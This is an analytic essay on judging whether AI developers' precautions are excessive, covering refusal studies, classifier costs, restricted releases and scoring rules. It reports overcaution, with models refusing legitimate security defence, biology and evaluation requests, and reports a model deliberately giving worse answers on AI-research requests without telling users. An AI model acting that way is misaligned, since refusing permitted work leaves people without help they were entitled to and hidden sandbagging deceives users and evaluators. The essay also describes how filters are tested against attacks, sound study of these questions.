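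Where harm is easy to recognise, a developer may not have to choose between safety and usefulness. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 older open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless requests in one test and still produced unsafe answers to 12% of the toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 had rates below 1% on both, which suggests that Airavata's refusals weren't necessary for safety. This argument is much weaker for biology, where dangerous and useful requests can be almost identical.

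### Defenders whom the filters mistake for attackers

Security workers have the same problem, since they study attacks to stop them. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The refusal rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening, which means making a system more difficult to break into.

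The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim of permission from the first group of requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Treating the claim as a warning sign penalizes honest users, and attackers can easily avoid refusals on that basis by leaving it out. There is still some reason to distrust the claim, because attackers can make it too.

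Current models still draw similar complaints, though nobody seems to have repeated the study on them. Vaughan (2026) counted at least ten substantial reports of false alarms from users of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, between April and July 2026, including one about routine system administration. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out in June, one researcher complained that it refused anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. These complaints show what kinds of work the filters interrupt but not how often, since satisfied users rarely file a report.

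The best-documented emergency is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. SANS, a security training organisation, traces it to the cyber test by OpenAI that also contributed to the company's August slowdown. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to reconstruct the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the real attack commands they needed to submit. They switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers and used to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

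Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the refusals. A victim without the hardware or skills to run a large open model would have lost more. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders in an active incident can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads". The company was milder in its disclosure, where it said the experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models and advised other companies to have a capable open model ready before an attack.

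This case comes closer to showing excess than the benchmarks do. A criminal who wanted help reading attack records could download GLM-5.2 for free, so the filters on the commercial models protected very little. The filters may still have been worthwhile for requests to write new attacks, where the commercial models were ahead. But a filter can't easily distinguish a user who wants to understand a page of attack commands from one who wants to run them.

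Checking who the user is could solve much of this, because a verified employer is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. Anthropic now offers three tiers of access for security work. Individuals can apply for the Defense tier, while the other two are for organisations and cover at most 75 and 25 approved users. The filters may still block permitted work by approved users. Verification also has to happen before an emergency, since a company under attack can't wait for approval.

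### How the cost of classifiers fell

Filters also use computing power, and developers can pass that cost on to customers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An improved version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

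A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three newer ones:

| Design | Computing cost of the filter | Serious flaws per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
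| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The old design missed attacks that could be recognized only by reading the request and answer together, such as a request to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The second design catches more of these but costs 50% more to run. The third saves money by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only about 10% to a better one. The last design starts with a probe, a simple calculation on signals the model already produces while writing its answer. It costs almost nothing to run and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic.

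Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to the computing required, down from 23.7%, and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first improvement is solid, but the second is probably overstated because its two figures were measured differently. The 0.38% comes from a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of queries that the new filter flagged during a month when it couldn't block anything. Cunningham and colleagues found that an updated version of the old design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the new design cut refusals by about a third from that level.

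(The paper's headline saving, a factor of 40, is relative to the expensive second design. Compared with the original, the last design is about 29 times cheaper.)

The 23.7% compute overhead wasn't excessive in early 2025 if the risk required a filter that strong, because Anthropic had nothing that worked as well with less compute. A developer that accepted the same overhead today for weaker protection would be wasting most of that compute. So an assessor looking for excess has to compare a safeguard with the alternatives available when the developer chose it.

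An average refusal rate over all traffic also hides which users are refused. If 1 query in 200 comes from a biologist, and only biologists are refused, then an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that 10% of biologists' queries are refused.

### Fable 5's biology filter

Fable 5 originally blocked almost all biology queries, and nearly all of the burden fell on one group of users. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task and the excessive blocking became a running joke. The August update removed about 85% of these interruptions, which mostly helped people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork, and doctors and nurses with clinical ones.

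Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad purposes). If so, most of the original blocking protected nobody. That is good evidence of excess in hindsight, but the better filter didn't exist in June. To build it, Anthropic had to rewrite its rules with advice from experts, produce new training data and retrain the filter. Anthropic says the alternative at launch was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. Compared with that, a student who got an answer about cell division from a weaker model lost little.

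Professional biologists are worse off. The updated filter still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. Nothing published suggests this part of the filter is unnecessary. A verification programme for life scientists should reduce the disruption, as it should in security.

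The filters also made Fable 5 harder to grade. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also held back private questions because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Readers of the scores therefore knew less about a powerful model than they otherwise would have. Giving evaluators special access would fix most of this without loosening restrictions for the public.

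A restriction on requests about cutting-edge AI development drew more anger. Fortune (2026) found in Fable 5's 319-page safety document that the model would give worse answers to these requests without telling users. In biology and security, users were told that a weaker model had taken over, so they could look for help elsewhere. An AI researcher might have unknowingly built on a deliberately bad answer. Even someone who thinks AI research needs such a restriction can object to hiding it. Telling users would remove much of the harm, though it would also help people probe the filter's limits.

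### Restricting Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Everyone outside the programme had to use weaker models.

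Firefox gives a rough idea of what they missed. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, found 22 flaws in the browser earlier in the year, and Mythos Preview then found 271. The model probably doesn't explain all of that twelvefold difference, since Mozilla had learned from the first search and may have searched harder the second time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also gives some credit to other AI models. But it describes a real change in quality from only a few months earlier, when AI-written bug reports were known mostly for wasting maintainers' time.

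Other projects gained much less. Mythos Preview scanned 178,000 lines of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and listed five "confirmed" flaws. CyberScoop reports that human researchers found four of them were false alarms or had no effect on security. Curl's developers had already used other AI tools to fix hundreds of bugs. A maintainer of similarly well-checked software who was left out of the programme may have lost very little.

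The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the model was exceptional. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he notes that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Reproducing a known result is easier than finding it, because researchers know roughly what to look for. If Schneier is right, though, the restriction hurt defenders less than the Firefox figures suggest, and it also protected the public less, since attackers could have used the same public models.

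Software makers outside the 50-partner programme probably lost most from being excluded, especially those with a lot of old and badly tested code. Small companies are also vulnerable. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which at least a fifth of the previous year's cyber incidents hit companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those involved a flaw in a system. But most small companies rely on other companies to write their software and fix its flaws, and many lack the staff to install the fixes quickly. A small company whose employees use Firefox benefited from Mythos Preview without having access to it.

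None of this shows that the restriction was excessive. Given the model's results in AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic had reason for caution, and it didn't release a model of that class with safeguards until June. Opening access earlier might not have helped defenders much, because by May they were limited by how fast they could check and fix flaws. Finding thousands more would have added to the backlog, and wider access would have let attackers find the same flaws. Anthropic could perhaps have reduced the restriction's downsides by admitting more maintainers of important software, though that would have created more places from which access could leak.

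### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

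Documented losses are hard to find. Customers had only three days to start relying on Fable 5, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. Security teams with access to Mythos 5 had no equal substitute from Anthropic, and some government organisations did not get it back until 26 June. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the work they lost. A similar shutdown today would probably do far more damage, because companies have had months to build products on these models.

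The order came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave investors a reason to worry. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated that the withdrawal barely changed the company's most likely value, about $1.1 trillion, but made very bad outcomes more likely. Most of that extra risk disappeared when the order ended. This is a forecaster's judgment, so it can't establish what the order cost. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

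Some of the disruption outlasted the order. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter to block a reported way of misusing the model for cyberattacks. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would fall back to Opus 4.8 as a result. Programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute therefore got a slightly worse product.

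The way the episode ended suggests that a filter could replace a total shutdown, but the filter took more than two weeks to arrive. Whether the shutdown was excessive in the meantime depends on how dangerous the reported method was, and on whether Anthropic could have temporarily blocked most cyber requests, as it had done with biology. The public evidence doesn't settle either point. Either way, the government chose this precaution, so an assessor shouldn't hold it against Anthropic.

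### Compliance costs for small developers

Many safety costs are fixed, so they weigh more on small developers. Testing the last of Anthropic's classifier designs took an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks by outside testers, or about a year's work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is roughly $174,000. This sum is negligible for a company with a billion users, but it might be a tenth of the payroll at a startup with ten employees. The finished filter would still add only about 1% to the startup's running costs.

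Most of the figures in public debate are projections, and they differ widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements of its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average "high-risk" system, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the proposal, put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000. The higher figure includes setting up a quality management system, which some companies already have and others would need to build.

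Neither figure is a measurement, and neither is very informative about frontier developers. The Act's "high-risk" rules cover uses such as screening job applicants, and a company can be subject to them without training a model. California's revenue threshold and the relief in the EU's code of practice already remove some of the burden on small developers of large models.

A simple way to measure excess precaution would be to ask twenty small developers how many hours they spent on each duty, and then check whether the work led them to find or fix anything. If a developer's models were weak, paperwork that took 500 hours and changed nothing might well be excessive, but 500 hours might be far too few for a small company with a very capable model.

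### Benefits lost through delay

Advocates of faster release expect AI to cure diseases, so projections of the harm from delay can be enormous. Suppose a new model would help researchers develop a drug that saves 12,000 lives a year. If delaying the model by a month pushes back every later step by a month, 1,000 more people die, but if the drug would have spent that month waiting for a place in a clinical trial anyway, the delay causes no additional deaths. The estimate depends almost entirely on which step limits the drug's progress, and very little on how capable the model is.

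Most of the measured delays are short, like OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026. The harm they caused is unknown, because it's hard to estimate what customers would have done with an earlier Astra, or how much of that they did later anyway. A developer can also avoid a delay by accepting a different drawback, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's crude biology filter.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the classic case of a delay that looks excessive. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates had already built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

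The delay in releasing the full model did little harm. For nine months, most researchers had to study smaller versions of a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs but often drifted off topic. The delay also provided little protection, because others could soon copy the work.

In 2025 OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected publicly. He thought publishing the full model at once would probably have turned out fine, but that this didn't make it responsible given what people knew in 2019.

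## How much precaution is justified and how a score should treat it

Brundage's view of GPT-2 rests on the difference between a precaution that proved unnecessary and one that was unreasonable at the time. Buying fire insurance is reasonable even if the house never burns down. Unlikely disasters usually don't happen, so a grader who judged precautions by how things turned out would mark down almost every developer that guarded against one.

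### Choosing a level of protection under uncertainty

Suppose a developer has to choose a level of protection before it knows what its model requires. Each unit of protection below the requirement causes a loss of a, and each unit above it causes a loss of b. F(q) is the probability that the requirement turns out to be q or lower.

Adding a little protection at level q saves a per unit if the requirement is higher than q, and wastes b per unit if it is lower. The developer should keep adding protection until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

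a × (1 − F(q)) = b × F(q), which gives F(q) = a ÷ (a + b)

The best level is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile of the requirement, which is the level that has probability a/(a + b) of being enough. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a vendor who has to order newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

Take a requirement that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 4. If too little and too much protection are equally costly, the quantile is one half and the best level is 2.5. If a shortfall is nine times as costly, the quantile is nine tenths and the best level is 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7. The table compares three choices when a is 9 and b is 1:

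| Protection | Average excess | Average shortfall | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| 3.7 | 1.215 | 0.015 | 1.35 |
| 4.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

A developer that chooses 3.7 will have more protection than it needed nine times out of ten. Choosing 2.5 would still have had almost three times the expected cost, even though the extra protection looks wasteful afterwards. Choosing 4 has an expected cost only 11% higher than the best choice.

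Better evidence reduces the need for precaution. If tests narrowed the requirement to between 1 and 2, the best level would be 1.9 and the expected loss would fall by two thirds, to 0.45.

Companies tend to choose too little protection because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Under the formula, a company that bore only a ninth of the harm from a shortfall, but the full cost of any excess, would choose 2.5 when 3.7 is best for society overall.

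This calculation assumes that the burden of precaution rises at a constant rate, that the developer knows this burden and the range of possible requirements, and that it chooses a level only once. In practice, the burden often rises faster. The last few improvements to a filter may block far more harmless requests than the first few did, which would lower the best level of precaution. The range is also partly a guess, and if its upper end should have been 6, a developer at 3.7 could fall far short of the required level.

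Irreversible harm makes these assumptions even harder to defend. If a shortfall were 99 times as bad as excess, the best level would be 3.97, and if no finite number could represent the harm, the best level would be the top of the range. When the range has no clear top, the formula doesn't give a stopping point.

Waiting to learn more also has value when a decision is irreversible, as the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974. Suppose publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 15 but has a 10% chance of doing harm worth 100. Publishing now is worth 5 on average. If a delay does harm worth 2 but reveals whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 11.5 on average, because the developer publishes only in the 90% of cases where the model is safe.

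The developer of a closed model has less reason to wait, since it can tighten its safeguards after release. METR (2026) argues in an essay on biological risk that a few months at a higher risk may be tolerable for such a model if misuse is unlikely, but that this reasoning fails for irreversible releases.

### The safeguards of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections designed for models past its biological-weapons threshold, although it hadn't established that Opus 4 was past it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company prepared early because it wanted to be able to apply the protections before it needed them and expected to have to refine them. When Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed the protections.

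The precaution was fairly narrow. Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, didn't get the new protections. The filters initially covered only biological weapons, and vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. The company reasoned in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together take a model across it.

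The test results were mixed. On 350 virology problems, ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models. On ten questions that required a thorough literature search, it got four right, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Experts thought it could greatly help people with some laboratory experience but could also set them back months with its errors. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher's view that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't be sure it was dangerous. OpenAI soon treated its GPT-5 reasoning model the same way.

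Google DeepMind followed in August with safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that had reached only the company's alert level. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker would still need restricted materials and specialised skills.

Anthropic learned that it could run these safeguards at a reasonable cost, which later fell substantially. It had less success persuading other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and found that its uncertainty made the case for action weak.

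The best evidence on whether the models of that period were dangerous comes from a trial that ran from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading models from the three companies, without the safety classifiers, and the rest had only the internet.

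Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which is too few to establish much. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 skilled forecasters and specialists to predict the result. The result surprised most of them, according to METR, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk. So the safeguards of 2025 probably exceeded what the risk from novices required at the time.

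But no company could have waited for this evidence. The results appeared nine months after Anthropic's decision, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The result is also weak evidence about later models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice and that the 2026 models were more accurate. The novices' lack of practical skill was therefore only part of what held them back.

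By June 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, the company said it had blocked scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

The 2025 safeguards were probably early, but they were still a good decision. They cost relatively little, the companies could reverse them, and a year later Anthropic had well-tested filters for a model that needed them. METR similarly concludes from the trial that companies should have safeguards ready before a study shows they are necessary, because safeguards take months to build.

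### Restraint when rivals don't stop

A pause in development costs a company far more than a filter does, and it might also cost the public something. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, defends the decision to drop the company's pause commitment. The competitive part of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The public faces risk from all frontier developers, so one company's restraint removes only part of it.
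2. A careful company that stops alone falls behind less careful ones, and loses influence and some of its ability to do safety research.
3. A pause is unlikely to persuade rivals or governments to act, because the company would have to stop long before it could convince anyone else that its models were dangerous.
4. Therefore, a careful company shouldn't promise in advance to stop whatever its rivals do.

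Karnofsky also thinks it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop unilaterally today, because doing so would make the company look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He accepts that it could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts he could specify them well enough for a company to commit to stopping in advance.

A careful company can make the world less safe by slowing down. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to be first to build a very powerful AI. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company is first and 20% if the careless one is, so the total risk is 12.5%. Now suppose the careful company slows down, which cuts its own risk to 1% but also cuts its chance of being first to 10%. The total risk rises to 18.1%.

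If slowing down had reduced the developer's chance of being first only to 45%, the total risk would have fallen to about 11.5%. Even with the larger drop, slowing down would have reduced the total risk if the rival's risk had been below 6%. So the argument works only if the rival is much more dangerous and the delay greatly reduces the developer's chance of being first.

Every company can use this argument, because each can believe it is the careful one. If each of two companies puts its own risk at 5% and the other's at 20%, neither will slow down, and at least one is wrong. Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real but point out that it gives Anthropic a reason to push harder for regulation than it seems to be doing.

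In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model such a race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. In the simplest version, where teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each of them chooses:

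s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams, and e runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much each team minds another team winning. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. But if e is 0.5 or less, two teams choose full safety.

The model supports Karnofsky's view that competition makes safety a collective problem, but it gives less support to the idea that restraint backfires. If one of the two teams chose full safety while the other stayed at 0.5, the careful team would win only one race in eight, but the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 44%. In this model, extra caution can increase total risk only if the rival was already the more dangerous team.

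Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. That is a reason for scorecards to be careful about publishing capability estimates. Their model leaves out reputation, though, and a good scorecard would give companies a reason to compete on safety too.

An assessor shouldn't lower the requirement for one company because a rival is careless. The company's model is just as dangerous either way, so the grade should still reflect the shortfall, with the company's explanation printed beside it. Competition is also a weak excuse for missing filters, because a filter that adds 1% to running costs won't give a rival the lead.

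### The precautionary principle

Critics of precaution made a more general version of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Much of the debate concerns the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, contains a strong form that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially harmful activity.

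The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but not from the disease. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and withholding it.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, for example, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that people used less heating as a result, and that this killed more people than the accident did.

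Defenders of the principle reply that false alarms are rarer than critics suggest. For a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and judged that only four really were false alarms. This is useful evidence against the critics' examples, but it doesn't show how often precaution is unnecessary, because nobody knows how many false alarms are missing from such lists.

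A narrower version of the principle avoids much of Sunstein's objection. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues for choosing the option with the least bad worst case only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, has little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and faces an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. The threats also have to be realistic.

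A filter against biological weapons meets these conditions fairly well. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a given model will help cause a pandemic, most users lose little from the filter, and a pandemic is clearly unacceptable. Withholding a general-purpose model for a year is harder to justify this way, because people might lose a great deal, including medical advances. The principle doesn't help decide whether one developer should stop while its rivals continue, because either choice could end in catastrophe.

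### Rewarding, ignoring or penalising excess

When a developer exceeds its requirement, a score can add marks, leave the grade unchanged, or deduct marks. The choice affects how much the developer loses by exceeding the requirement, so the quantile formula can predict how the developer will respond.

Suppose again that the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4. Each unit of excess costs the developer 1 in computing and lost customers, and each unit of shortfall costs it 9 through a worse grade.

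| Scoring rule | Effect on the grade per unit of excess | Total cost to the developer per unit of excess | Level it would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward excess | +0.5 | 0.5 | 3.84 |
| Ignore excess | 0 | 1 | 3.70 |
| Deduct a little | −1 | 2 | 3.45 |
| Deduct as much as for a shortfall | −9 | 10 | 2.42 |

Rewarding excess moves the developer only slightly above 3.7 here, but if the reward were greater than 1, each extra unit would be profitable and the developer would have no reason to stop. A developer rewarded for excess would also choose the precautions that earned the most marks for the least money. Blocking every biology question is easier than building an accurate filter, and a developer with a harmless model could raise its grade by adding restrictions that protect nobody.

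Outsiders sometimes praise precaution for its own sake. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls OpenAI's decision to label ChatGPT Agent "High" a best practice. The praise was reasonable because OpenAI had evidence that the model was near the threshold. But a scorecard that gave marks for the label alone would also reward a company that put it on every model without testing any.

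Deducting marks for excessive precaution would lead a developer to protect less and give it a reason to delay safeguards until it could prove its model was dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind might all have lost marks in 2025 for safeguards that turned out to be good preparation. Deductions would also penalize some safeguards twice, because a developer with an annoying filter already loses customers.

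Backup safeguards can also look excessive until something fails. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model that, with its separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests. Earlier models had refused them more often. The variants with full production safeguards refused them throughout, and OpenAI fixed the weakness before release. An assessor who deducted marks for overlapping safeguards would have discouraged the ones that stopped these requests.

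Ignoring excess is the best of the three rules, provided the assessor sets the requirement sensibly. In the example, this rule leads the developer to choose 3.7, the level that is best for everyone, because the penalty for a shortfall matches the harm it would do. A real grade is unlikely to match that harm as closely, so the assessor should build the margin into the requirement. If the evidence supports anything from 1 to 4 and a shortfall would be far worse than an excess, the requirement should be close to 4. Anything below that then counts as a shortfall, even if no harm results.

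The rule's main drawback is that it gives developers no reason to do better once they have passed. Including preparation for future models in the requirement would partly fix this, because early work on safeguards that take a long time to build would still count.

### Reporting usefulness and access separately

One good argument for penalizing excessive precaution is that developers don't bear all the burdens it creates. Biologists, for example, may be too small a share of a company's customers for their complaints to matter much. A scorecard can report these burdens without changing the safety grade.

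Google DeepMind already does something like this. It counts refusals of harmless requests as failures to follow instructions, not as good safety results. In its automated tests, Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on content safety but scored 9.9 points lower on a measure of following instructions while staying safe. Reporting the two results separately lets readers decide how much each one matters.

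A scorecard could publish three separate results for each developer:

| Result | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether each safeguard meets its requirement |
| Usefulness | The share of legitimate requests refused, by type of user, and any added price or delay |
| Access | Who can get exemptions, how long approval takes, and whether independent testers can examine the model |

Fable 5 illustrates this. At launch, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". If the safeguards met their requirement, the model would have passed on safety and done badly on usefulness for biology. When Anthropic narrowed the filter in August, the usefulness result would have improved and the safety result would have stayed the same. If it had instead improved usefulness by letting dangerous requests through, the safety result would have fallen.

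A precaution's downsides should still count in the safety result when they increase risk. For example, filters stopped Hugging Face from analysing an attack on its own systems, which hindered its security work as well as being inconvenient. An assessor should subtract that kind of harm from the protection the filters provide, because the requirement concerns the total effect on risk.

The usefulness result should also show when a developer last checked whether it still needed each precaution, and what evidence would lead it to relax one. Without such checks, a temporary safeguard for a poorly understood model could remain for years after tests showed that the model was harmless.
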